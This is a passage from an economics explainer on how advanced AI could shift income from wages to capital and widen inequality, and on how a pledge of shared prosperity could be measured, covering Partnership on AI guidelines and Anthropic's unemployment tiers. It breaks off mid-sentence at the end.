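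Automation by itself would have been shrinking labour's share of income since the first spinning machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that other technologies prevented this by creating new tasks that people did better than machines, which they call the reinstatement effect. In the nineteenth century, for example, new jobs appeared for engineers, repairmen and railway conductors. About half of US employment growth from 1980 to 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. But they estimate that in the three decades before 2019, displacement of workers by automation was stronger and reinstatement considerably weaker than in the preceding decades.

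New tasks help workers only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines, and very capable AI might take over those tasks immediately. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats new jobs as new combinations of old mental operations. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, consists of defining a goal, writing, reading, judging and deciding whether to try again. A machine that could already do all of these could do the new job as soon as it existed.

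### How more capital changes the split

The task model deals with which jobs machines can do. The split of income also depends on how many machines there are. Economists often describe production with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ:

Y = (aKᵖ + (1 − a)Lᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight on capital, which rises when machines take over tasks. In a competitive market, each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. Differentiating the function gives a return on capital of r = a(Y/K)^(1 − p) and a wage of w = (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1 − p). Multiplying each by its quantity and dividing one by the other makes Y cancel out:

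rK/wL = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)ᵖ

This is the ratio of capital income to labour income. When σ is below 1, p is negative, so giving each worker more capital lowers the ratio. The extra machines reduce the return on every machine so much that their owners' share of income falls. When σ is above 1, p is positive and the owners' share rises. When σ is exactly 1, the shares don't change.

Suppose capital's share starts at 40%, so the ratio of capital's share to labor's is 40/60, or 0.667. Capital per worker then rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.8, p is −0.25 and the ratio is multiplied by about 0.56, to 0.375. Capital's share falls to 0.375/1.375, or about 27%. With an elasticity of 1.5, p is one-third and the ratio is multiplied by about 2.15, to 1.44. Capital's share rises to about 59%. The table applies the same formulas to an economy that starts with $100,000 of output per worker.

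| | Output per worker | Wage | Capital income per worker | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | 40% |
| Ten times the capital, σ = 0.8 | $216,000 | $157,000 | $59,000 | 27% |
| Ten times the capital, σ = 1 | $251,000 | $151,000 | $100,000 | 40% |
| Ten times the capital, σ = 1.5 | $312,000 | $128,000 | $184,000 | 59% |

Wages more than double in every case, even where labour's share drops to 41%. In this function, extra capital never lowers wages. Wages can fall only when *a* rises, which means that machines take over work people used to do. A forecast of falling wages therefore needs an assumption about automation, because a high elasticity alone isn't enough.

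### Why chips and robots might earn nearly everything

"Capital" in that function includes both software, which costs almost nothing to copy, and machines, which someone has to build. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) separates the two by placing one production function inside another. The inner function combines human thinking and AI software to produce instructions, and the outer function combines those instructions with physical capital, which includes factories, computer chips and robots. The elasticity of substitution between instructions and physical capital is below 1, because neither can produce anything without the other.

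Growiec and colleagues work out three scenarios without any new policy:

- **AI remains a tool.** People and AI need each other, and human thinking is the scarcer of the two. AI software's share of income rises for a while and then shrinks towards zero, and labour and physical capital each keep a stable share. Inequality also rises at first and then returns towards its earlier level.
- **AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others.** Workers move into the remaining tasks, where they are scarce and well paid. Output grows much more than in the tool scenario and inequality may stay high for longer, but the long-run shares are the same.
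- **Transformative AI can do every essential task.** Human thinking is no longer necessary, so it stops holding back growth. Physical capital becomes the scarce input and its share rises towards 100%, while the shares of labour and AI software both fall towards zero.

AI software would earn little, even in an economy that runs on it, because a program can be copied onto all the available hardware almost at once, whereas building another data centre takes materials, energy and time. This extends the scarce-chip row of the translation example to the whole economy. The software's share could still rise sharply for some time before hardware became the limit, which would make the initial rise in inequality steeper.

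The paper also considers a dual economy in which AI systems own a growing share of the capital. The economy would grow fast, but people would get little of the gains, and inequality among them might fall as their part of the economy stagnated. A government could then keep a promise to limit inequality among people but still break a promise to share the gains with them.

### From factor shares to inequality

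A higher capital share makes incomes less equal only because people own such different amounts of capital. Growiec and colleagues express this with a variance formula. Once AI software's share is negligible, it reduces to:

inequality = (capital share)² × variance of capital + (labour share)² × variance of skills + 2 × capital share × labour share × covariance

The variances are of logarithms, so they measure proportional differences between people. The covariance is positive if people with valuable skills also tend to own more capital. Suppose, for illustration, that the variance is 1 for skills and 4 for capital, and that the covariance is 1. With a capital share of 40%, inequality is 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.48, or 1.48. At 59% it is about 2.04, and at 100% it is 4. Inequality rises even though people's relative holdings stay the same, because capital is more unequally held than skills and makes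 up a larger share of income.

The formula is better for showing the direction of a change than its size. It can't handle people with no capital, because zero has no logarithm. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The paper has a second version for incomes that avoids logarithms. Both versions assume that capital stays as concentrated as it is today.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The figures come from *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay by an economist and a podcaster. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise from 0.42 to about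 0.75. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Trammell and Patel expect the figure to rise above 0.75, because the capital that poorer people own would gain less from AI. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes, which don't help build robots or run data centres. The gains would go mainly to shares, and perhaps even more to young private companies, which few people can invest in. Private firms' portion of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

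#### Why the gap could keep growing

The essay takes its title from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the 2013 book in which economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the growth. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past. They argue that tools such as hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. If machines no longer need workers, they argue, extra capital will keep earning good returns and nothing will automatically slow the growth of inequality.

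Trammell and Patel expect that the income Gini would then settle at a level such as 0.95 if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and suffered no shocks to their wealth. If saving rates differed, it would keep climbing. Suppose one family has $10 million and another has $1 million, both earn 10% a year, and the richer one saves 80% of its income while the other saves 50%. Their fortunes grow by 8% and 5% a year. After 50 years, the richer family has about 41 times as much as the other, up from 10 times at the start, and the poorer family has no wages to help it catch up.

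This claim is about relative incomes, and Trammell and Patel allow that absolute wages "may even be very high" after full automation. They use "full automation" to mean that labour is no longer necessary for producing what people want, though people could still work for pay.

### Could wages themselves collapse?

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more of these tasks. Wages rise at first because the economy becomes more productive and people are still scarce in the tasks that only they can do. Eventually, so few of those tasks remain that some people must compete with machines, and a worker then earns only what an equivalent unit of capital earns.

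The turning point depends on how much capital there is. If there are ten units of capital for every unit of labour, workers lose their scarcity value completely when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%. In an example with that much capital and tasks that are hard to substitute for one another, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon fall by about 85%. Healthy wage growth early in automation would therefore be weak evidence about what happens to wages later.

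The paper simulates four futures, all with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks:

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

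The paper's starting values imply that the wage "collapse" is a fall of about 64% from the initial level. Meanwhile, output grows by 18% a year in the long run once automation is complete. In the bout-of-automation scenario, wages recover because capital eventually becomes plentiful again relative to the work that machines can do, which makes workers scarce for the tasks they can't do.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more reassuring conclusion about wages but the same conclusion about labour's share. The paper distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, but it can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of supplementary work. As computing power becomes abundant, AI takes on all the bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it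 alongside AI. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people.

Wages would then depend on the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker. If it cost $80,000 a year to have AI do an architect's work, no firm would pay an architect more than $80,000. But architects would still earn that much, because employing one frees $80,000 of computing power for other uses. People who do supplementary work would earn less than the cost of replacing them, so nobody would automate their work.

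Restrepo uses a thought experiment to argue that total wages would be higher than before AGI. A representative group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce exactly what they did before. If markets are efficient, moving them there can't raise total output, so they must already add at least that much to output outside the zone. Their combined wages therefore can't be below the old level.

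Total wages at that level could still be a tiny part of the economy. If they rose from $60 billion to $90 billion and stayed there while income from computing power grew to $9 trillion, labour's share would be about 1%. Higher total wages also don't protect every worker. If computing power is the constraint, AI takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, the people who did that task can suddenly lose income with each breakthrough.

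### Would some work stay with people?

All of these forecasts depend on how much work will still require people. If even a few essential tasks do, those tasks can limit how much the whole economy produces, and the people who do them can charge more as other things get cheaper. This is the Baumol effect, which helps explain why a haircut costs more than it used to even though barbers are hardly any faster.

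In Korinek and Suh's model, however, wages depend on how fast human tasks disappear compared with how fast capital accumulates, so they can collapse even if some tasks always remain that only people can do. With the paper's parameters, the threshold is 18% a year, the rate at which capital grows in the model once nearly everything is automated. If the remaining human tasks shrink by 12% a year, wages eventually grow by 12% a year and labour's share of income approaches 100%. If they shrink by 20% a year, wages collapse and labour's share goes to zero. If real economies accumulated capital more slowly, the threshold would be lower, and a slower loss of human tasks would be enough to make wages collapse.

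High pay for the remaining tasks would also create a strong incentive to automate them, so bottlenecks may not last. Trammell and Patel argue that if machines that fully replace people can be built at any price, rising wages will eventually make building them profitable. This seems right for work where only the result matters, but less convincing for roles in which a society chooses to keep a human. Korinek and Suh give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even after full automation became technically possible.

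#### People who want to be served by people

Customers may also prefer human workers. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell first states this objection as strongly as possible. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 points of satisfaction, and human services up to 1.

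Prices reflect the satisfaction from one more unit, which is 10e⁻ᴷ for machine-made goods and e⁻ᴸ for human services, where K and L are the amounts per person. If human services stay fixed at one unit per person, they take about 9% of spending when each person has one unit of goods, 52% with five units and 99% with ten. People who already have ten units of goods will pay very little for an eleventh, so they spend nearly all their money on concerts and other things that machines can't supply. Even a mild taste for human service could therefore keep labour's share high.

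Trammell nevertheless thinks that labour's share will probably fall, for three main reasons. First, things other than human service would also stay scarce, such as natural beaches and patented products. Second, enjoying a human service takes time. Third, the alternatives to human service will keep improving. Some people already prefer a driverless taxi, and would not switch to one with a driver even if that ride were free.

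The third reason is that inventors keep creating new products, so people don't run out of machine-made things to want. Coca-Cola's original drink made up more than 50% of US soda sales in 1940 but makes up less than 20% now. Its competitors offered a growing range of alternatives rather than perfect copies. Similarly, Forethought cites Hubmer (2023), which found that richer Americans spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share fell anyway as the country got richer.

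The soda analogy is suggestive, but how people feel about a drink's brand may be a poor guide to how they feel about other people. Trammell concedes that audiences spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch stronger chess programs. But human services would have to expand enormously to keep labour's share high. The US arts, entertainment and recreation sector is 1.1% of GDP, and its wages are less than 0.6%. Labour's share could also stay high without helping the typical worker if a few star performers earned most of the money.

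### Cheaper goods and thinner profits

Workers with a small share of income could still live well if AI made most things cheap. This is a good argument against using labour's share to measure living standards, and it is consistent with Restrepo's result. But not every price would fall. Suppose a household spends half of its $40,000 income on goods AI can make and half on housing. If the goods became 90% cheaper and housing costs doubled, the same purchases would cost $2,000 for goods and $40,000 for housing, which is $2,000 more than the household's income.

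Scarce resources can also hurt wages directly. Korinek and Suh added to their model a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages then peaked after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers earned no more than an equivalent unit of capital. The resource limits how much capital is worth building, so capital accumulation can no longer keep up with automation. Trammell and Patel put the worldwide share of income from natural resources at around 5%, with little sign of an increase, so this problem may be slow to arrive.

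Competition may well reduce the owners' economic rent, as it does for the AI developers who undercut one another in the translation example, but it doesn't remove the ordinary return on a useful machine. The models of Restrepo and of Korinek and Suh already assume perfect competition, and labour's share still goes to zero in them once machines can do everything. The return on machines falls as they multiply only if the machines depend on something scarcer, such as workers or land.

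Wear and tear is a better reason to expect owners to gain less than the capital share suggests. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the graphics chips used for AI lose about 30% of their value each year. An owner who earns $400,000 a year from $1 million of chips would need about $300,000 of it to keep the chips' total value at $1 million, leaving $100,000 to spend or invest.

### What past elasticities can tell us

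Past evidence suggests that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is usually below 1, at least in the United States. Trammell and Patel cite a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, published between 1961 and 2017. The studies used a range of methods, which makes the finding fairly robust. Growth in rich countries has also been roughly steady for centuries. If capital could already expand production without more workers, growth should have accelerated.

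The studies measured economies in which machines needed people, so they can't show what the elasticity would be if machines no longer did. A sceptic could still reasonably conclude from them that more AI capital will raise labour's share, as in the 0.8 row of the table. Trammell and Patel accept the low estimates for the past but predict a break with them. Their forecast therefore depends on judgments about future technology, and the historical estimates neither support nor refute it.

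A low elasticity of substitution might not protect workers. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation lowers labour's share whatever the elasticity, because it changes who does the tasks. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse even with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. Data on which tasks AI has taken over and how many new ones still need people would be more informative than another estimate of the elasticity from old data.

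### The assumptions behind the disagreements

The dispute over wages comes largely from different starting points. In Restrepo's comparison, the economy before AGI has no computing power, and people produce everything with their own skills. Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which machines already do about 61% of tasks and make the remaining workers much more productive. In their model, wages are the same with no automation as with full automation, and wages collapse from the high level they reach under partial automation.

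Today's economy is more like Korinek and Suh's starting point. Workers in a zone without AGI would need tractors, buildings and electricity, and have to outbid AI companies for them. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, the annual return on a unit of capital roughly triples after full automation, so equipment that used to support high wages becomes expensive to use. Restrepo acknowledges that the thought experiment fails if other finite resources matter, but expects AGI to expand the supply of many of them. Whether wages fall below today's level therefore depends mostly on how quickly the supply of machines and energy can grow. Faster technological progress would also help, since the returns to both labour and capital rose when Korinek and Suh let AI speed up research.

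The disagreement over labour's share is about whether work for people will run out. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) attributes the differences between Korinek and Suh's four scenarios to how complex human tasks are and how fast AI progresses. If the most complex tasks are always beyond AI's abilities and progress is slow enough, wages can grow forever. Those who expect labour's share to stay high because people want human service similarly assume that inventors won't keep finding machine-made things that people prefer.

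Inequality depends on a separate set of assumptions. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, separates their claim that labour's share will go to zero from their claim about what could then contain inequality. It also lists questions that the debate had mixed together, including how easily machines replace workers and how much investment returns differ. For the gap between fortunes to keep growing, some families must save more or earn higher returns than others for generations. If small savers could buy into the same companies as wealthy families on the same terms, the difference in returns would disappear.

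Inequality would depend most on who owns the capital. Korinek and Suh's main model has a single representative household that receives both the wages and the capital income, so a collapse in wages doesn't make it poor. A real household with no capital would lose most of its income. But if every household owned an equal part of the chips and robots, they would all have equal incomes even if labour's share fell to zero.

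## How could a promise of shared prosperity be measured?

Measuring shared prosperity requires first defining "shared". It could mean that everyone has enough, that the worst off gain most, that inequality does not grow, or that everyone owns a stake in what produces the wealth. The same growth can meet one of these definitions but not another, so nobody can test a pledge that leaves the word undefined.

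### Five households and $150,000

In a hypothetical economy, five households have yearly incomes of $20,000, $30,000, $50,000, $80,000 and $320,000. AI then raises the top income to $466,400 and every other income by 2%. Mean income grows by 30% and every household gains, but the richest gets $146,400 of the $150,000 in new income, and its share of total income rises from 64% to about 72%. The table compares this outcome with two other ways of dividing the same $150,000.

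| | Before AI | Nearly all to the top | Same percentage for all | Same amount for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest household | $20,000 | $20,400 | $26,000 | $50,000 |
| Second-poorest | $30,000 | $30,600 | $39,000 | $60,000 |
| Middle | $50,000 | $51,000 | $65,000 | $80,000 |
| Second-richest | $80,000 | $81,600 | $104,000 | $110,000 |
| Richest | $320,000 | $466,400 | $416,000 | $350,000 |
| Mean income | $100,000 | $130,000 | $130,000 | $130,000 |
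| Richest household's share | 64% | 72% | 64% | 54% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The comparison assumes that AI would have added $150,000 however people divided it, which opponents of redistribution dispute.

### Four meanings of a fair share

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, not how much others have. On this view, a neighbour's wealth doesn't make a hungry person's situation any worse. Whether the five households pass this test depends on where the line for "enough" is set. If it is $20,000, they all passed before AI arrived. If it is $25,000, the poorest household still falls $4,600 short, which is about 3% of what the richest one gained. Many statistical offices use a relative line instead, such as 60% of the median income. That line rises from $30,000 to $30,600, in step with the lower incomes,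 so one household is poor both before and after, and the large gain at the top doesn't affect the result.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that people who did not know which household they would be born into would accept inequality only if it made the poorest as well off as possible. If "shared" means that the worst off gain most, the economy fails, because the poorest household gained $400, the smallest gain in dollars. Rawls's own test instead compares the outcome with what other policies would have produced. Moving a tenth of the richest household's gain to the poorest would have raised the poorest income to about $35,000, but it is hard to know how much of that gain would still have occurred under such a policy.

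People who want gaps not to widen usually point to how money affects relationships between people. Someone with a large enough fortune can buy political influence and outbid others for things in fixed supply, such as housing near good schools. A household can therefore lose ground even as its income rises. Here the top income rises from 16 to about 23 times the bottom one, which clearly breaches a promise not to widen gaps.

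The argument for universal ownership is that it provides security. A share in the machines keeps paying when wages fall, and its owner doesn't depend on each new government to renew a benefit. The table can't show whether this reading of the promise is met, because it records incomes but not their sources. The poorest household's extra $400 could be a dividend or a pay rise. A pledge of this kind also needs to set a minimum size for the share, since giving everyone a single $10 share would satisfy the wording.

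### The case against distributional targets

Some critics reject all of these tests. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that the justice of a distribution depends on how people came to hold what they have, whatever pattern results. In his example, a million fans each choose to pay to watch a basketball star, who becomes rich without wronging anyone. He argued that a government could preserve its preferred pattern only by constantly interfering with such free choices. Customers also choose to pay for AI, but the argument is weaker where the money comes from economic rent, or where developers trained a system on people's work without consent or payment and then sold the system to replace them.

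Another objection is that a target for gaps can be met by destroying income. If the richest household's gain had vanished, its share of income would have fallen to 63.5%, meeting the target, but $146,400 would have been lost and nobody would have been better off. This is a good reason never to use a measure of gaps alone.

Targets may also slow growth, which does serious harm to the poor over time if growth reaches them. An income of $20,000 that grows by 2% a year reaches about $36,000 after 30 years, compared with $27,000 at 1%. In the five-household economy, though, the poorest household gained only 2% when the economy grew by 30%.

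The most practical objection to setting a target is that a statistic becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. This seems more a reason to choose the measure carefully than an argument against having a target.

### What the candidate measures catch and miss

US statisticians publish labour's share of income within weeks of the end of each quarter and revise it later. This measure shows directly whether income is moving from workers to owners, but it counts a chief executive's bonus as labour income. Statisticians also have to estimate how much of a shopkeeper's earnings is pay for work, and owner-managers can lower the share by taking profits instead of a salary. Labour's share can also fall while wages rise.

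**Median income after tax** is the after-tax income of the household in the middle, so a fortune at the top can't inflate it. In the United States, the annual figure comes out in September of the following year, so a pay cut in January can take 20 months to show up. Survey respondents also tend to under-report benefits and investment income. The median is easy to game because it doesn't measure how other households are doing. If the middle household has $50,000, taking $5,000 from the poorest household and giving it to the middle one would raise the median by 10%.

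The **top wealth share** is the share of all household wealth that belongs to, say, the richest 1%. The Federal Reserve estimates it quarterly, but relies on a detailed survey done only every three years. Private companies are hard to value, and owners can use trusts or low valuations to make their fortunes look smaller. The figure also follows the stock market, so a crash in AI shares would reduce it without making anyone else richer.

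The **Gini coefficient** is the average difference between every pair of incomes, counting each household's zero difference from itself, divided by twice the mean. For the five households before AI, that is $104,000 divided by $200,000, or 0.52. It usually comes from the same surveys as the median, so it has the same delay. It also can't show where in the income distribution a change happened. Moving $1,000 from the richest household to the second-poorest lowers the Gini exactly as much as moving it from the second-richest to the poorest. Governments can also make inequality look lower by switching from income before tax to income after tax.

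**Distributional national accounts** divide all national income among the population, including profits that companies keep and never pay out. In principle they are the best match for a promise about who gets the gains from growth. But they usually take a year or more to produce, and much of the income appears on nobody's tax return, so researchers have to decide whose it is. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman found that the top 1%'s share of US income had risen steeply since 1980. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, using much the same tax records, found that the top 1%'s after-tax share had hardly changed since the 1960s. A pledge that relied on these accounts would have to fix the method in advance, or the parties would argue about it when the pledge came due.

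**Unemployment and participation.** The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one. Its main advantage is that it is published monthly, with a delay of about a week. But it counts anyone who did one hour of paid work in the survey week as employed, and it leaves out people who have given up looking. Suppose 95 of 100 people in the labour force have jobs and 5 are searching. If AI displaces 10 workers and all 15 jobless people stop searching, the unemployment rate falls from 5% to zero. The participation rate, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, would fall in this case, but it also falls when a population ages. Governments can also lower the unemployment rate without creating jobs, by moving people into training schemes or onto disability benefits.

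**Access to AI.** A pledge of wide availability could be measured by counting users, a number companies already have. But someone with a few free questions a day counts the same as someone with unlimited use of the best model, so a developer could meet the target with its weakest product. Counts of training programmes, which would suit the AI Prosperity Compact, also ignore differences in quality. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) examined public disclosures from 2,972 companies and found that 31% claimed to have AI training programmes, but only 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage.

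### Does anyone need to know what AI caused?

Suppose median pay falls by 3% over five years in which firms adopt AI, interest rates rise and trade barriers go up. To isolate AI's effect, economists must estimate what pay would have been without it, which nobody can observe. Researchers at Anthropic noted that cause and effect are easier to establish when a shock is large and sudden, as in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. AI has mostly spread more gradually.

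The usual method compares occupations that are exposed to AI with others that are not. The result can depend on what researchers control for. In the American payroll study, the gap for young workers halved after controlling for education. The method can also understate the harm when effects spread to less exposed occupations. If translators who lose their work become drivers and push down drivers' pay, the gap between the two occupations shrinks even though AI has now hurt drivers too.

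A target can avoid the problem of attribution by applying to an outcome whatever its cause. Unemployment insurance already works this way. A laid-off clerk gets the same benefit whether they lost the job to software or to a recession. Likewise, a central bank with an inflation target is expected to bring inflation back down even if a war pushed it up. Attribution is still needed to assign blame, for example if a court had to decide what one developer owed the workers its product displaced.

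If a target ignores why incomes changed, a government could miss it because of an earthquake or meet it because of an oil boom. A relative measure reduces this risk. If the target compares growth in median income with growth in mean income, a recession that cuts every income by 5% doesn't affect the comparison.

### The Partnership on AI's targets

The most serious attempt to measure AI companies' own effect on shared prosperity came from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, universities and campaign groups. In *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity* (2021), it quoted the Asilomar and OECD principles and said it knew of no organisation that had turned such principles into verifiable targets. It proposed that AI companies pledge to be "good jobs positive", creating good jobs rather than destroying them, much as companies pledge to be carbon neutral.

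At a seminar recorded in GovAI's *Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova on Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*, Klinova explained that developers can't easily tell in advance whether a product will replace workers or help them, because this depends on who uses it and how the rest of the economy responds. Nobody can predict one factory's effect on the climate either, but its carbon emissions are a good enough proxy. The Partnership hoped to find a similar proxy for effects on jobs.

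The main measure the Partnership on AI considered was a firm's labour share, which is its wages divided by the value it adds. The Partnership wanted separate figures for different groups of workers, so that executives' pay would not hide what happened to everyone else. It also recognised that companies could make their figures look better by outsourcing low-paid work. For example, if a firm employs 100 engineers at $200,000 each and 100 data labellers at $20,000 each, moving the labellers to a contractor raises its average pay from $110,000 to $200,000 without anyone getting a raise. The Partnership therefore wanted the measure to include suppliers.

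Customers and competitors are harder to include. An online shop might keep its own labour share constant while driving traditional shops out of business, and the job losses would appear in neither its accounts nor its suppliers'. Its lower prices would also leave shoppers with money to spend elsewhere, which creates jobs in unrelated firms. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (Klinova and Korinek, 2021) proposed a framework for weighing the jobs an AI system displaces against those it creates, including through this extra spending. The Partnership conceded that predictions become less precise as effects become more indirect, and asked whether some effects were too remote to count.

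The analogy with carbon emissions seems to fail here because jobs have no common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so companies can add tonnes up. But losing a job is worse in a town with no other employer than in a booming city, and a new job may go to someone who never needed it.

#### From targets to a checklist

The Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) define AI's effect on shared prosperity as its effect on the "availability and quality of formal sector jobs" among different groups. They leave redistribution, including basic income, out of scope. This definition doesn't fit any of the four meanings of "shared" well. Losing a job would count as a loss even for someone who then lives comfortably on dividends, and owners' gains would not count directly.

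The central tool is a job impact assessment. An organisation checks for 10 signals of opportunity, such as new paid tasks for workers, and 18 signals of risk, such as close monitoring of staff. It marks a signal as present if there is any chance of that effect. Opportunities do not cancel out risks, because the people who benefit are often not the people who are harmed. Each risk needs its own plan. The assessment gives no overall score, and the Partnership describes it as "not prescriptive".

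Two of the signals come close to being measures. One is whether a system eliminates more than 10% of a job's tasks, weighted by their importance to the final product. A tool that replaced tasks worth 15% of a bookkeeper's work would need attention, but one that replaced only filing, worth 3%, would not. The other is the share of revenue that goes to workers, excluding top executives. It is a "very strong signal" that the system will help shared prosperity if that share is likely to hold steady or grow, and that it will harm it if the share is likely to shrink. Suppose AI raises a firm's revenue from $100 million to $150 million and its wage bill from $30 million to $36 million, with the same staff. Average pay rises 20%, but the firm fails this test because the workers' share falls from 30% to 24%.

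#### Did companies adopt them?

There is no clear public sign that any AI company has adopted the Guidelines. Staff at OpenAI, Intel and Mastercard endorsed them, but as individuals. The only endorsement in an organisation's name came from United for Respect, a workers' group. By contrast, the Partnership's framework for AI-generated images and video has named supporters, who had to publish case studies of how they applied it. The Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 16 of these case studies, from companies including Adobe, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) mentions 18 supporters of that framework but does not mention the jobs Guidelines. This omission doesn't prove that nobody uses them, but a non-profit would normally advertise a large company's commitment.

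The Guidelines had more influence on government, at least for a while. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Unveils Critical Steps to Protect Workers* (2024) lists a May 2024 commitment by Microsoft and the job site Indeed to follow a separate set of Labor Department principles "as appropriate to their workplace". The department published more detailed best practices that October. The Partnership's chief executive said these built on the Guidelines, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Acting Secretary Su unveils Artificial Intelligence Best Practices to improve job quality*. The department's page now carries a warning that it may not reflect policy since the administration changed in January 2025.

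Companies were unlikely to measure their effect on jobs voluntarily, because the results could be used against them. Klinova and Bell acknowledged in *Steering AI for shared prosperity* that groups like theirs have no power to regulate or enforce. In *Shared Prosperity Targets for the AI Industry*, they proposed that governments require AI companies to measure and disclose how many jobs they create, eliminate, improve or worsen. Little has happened since. The Partnership on AI's *Improving Labor Transparency in AI through Worker Inclusion* found that the documents developers publish about their models still do not cover effects on workers, with a partial exception for OpenAI's GPT-4. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO data, 72% of companies reported no AI impact assessment of any kind.

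### Anthropic's unemployment tiers

Anthropic (2026) avoided the problem of measuring one company's effect by using a national statistic. The economic policy framework it published in June recommends different US government responses at three levels of unemployment:

| Tier | Unemployment | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with workers changing jobs faster than usual | Prepare, with measures such as capital accounts and wage insurance |
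| 2 | About 10% | Expand unemployment insurance and retraining |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Replace lost income for the long term, with new taxes to pay for it |

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because it is widely understood, regularly measured and a direct sign of the labour market's health. Those are real advantages, and having data quickly matters in a crisis. Tying the response to the size of the shock also means nobody has to forecast AI's progress or prove that AI caused the job losses.

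As a promise, the framework is much less definite than its numbers make it look. It does not specify how long unemployment must stay at 10%, or who would declare that a tier had begun. The top threshold is particularly unclear. Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* points out that the US rate was about 10% in 1983 and 2009 but 25% in 1933. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, the difference between those peaks is about 25 million people. Anthropic was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this tier. It wrote that it was willing to pay its "fair share" but gave no figure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic did commit $350 million, but that money is for research and fellowships and does not depend on any tier.

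#### Lower pay without unemployment

A bigger problem is that AI could make workers poorer without raising unemployment. Suppose a labour force of 100 has 95 people in jobs that pay $60,000, and their wages are 60% of output. AI displaces 20 of them, who soon find other jobs at $40,000, while output grows by 10%. Unemployment is still 5%, and the economy stays in Tier 1. But total wages have fallen by 7%, from $5.7 million to $5.3 million, and labour's share of output has dropped from 60% to about 51%.

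The trigger could even miss the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, one of the scenarios Anthropic cites as a reason for having a framework. Wages in that model adjust until everyone has work, so unemployment would not rise however far pay fell. In practice, wages adjust more slowly, and a collapse would probably put many people out of work as well. But countries with weak unemployment benefits might come closer to the model, because people there can't afford to hold out for better pay.

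Anthropic's own model of AI's possible effects on the US economy, presented in *What will our economic future look like?*, raises a similar doubt. In its extreme scenario, economic growth reaches 15.4% a year by 2030, and wages in cognitive occupations fall 11.5% below where they would have been without AI. Unemployment rises to only 11.9%. That would qualify as Tier 2, but whether it qualified as Tier 3 would depend on which historical peak applied.

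Anthropic recognises that people may keep their jobs while their pay, security and quality of work decline. The framework advises governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income as well, but it sets no thresholds for them. Anthropic has considered wages as a marker before, in an earlier set of scenarios whose middle case was described by "measurable wage declines and job losses". A simple fix would be to start Tier 2 when unemployment reaches 10% or when inflation-adjusted median pay falls 5% below its level in a fixed year. Pay figures are slower and noisier than unemployment figures, so the government might have to wait for several quarters of decline before acting.

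### A pledge that could fail

The Asilomar line that prosperity from AI "should be shared broadly" could become a testable pledge if a national government rewrote it like this:

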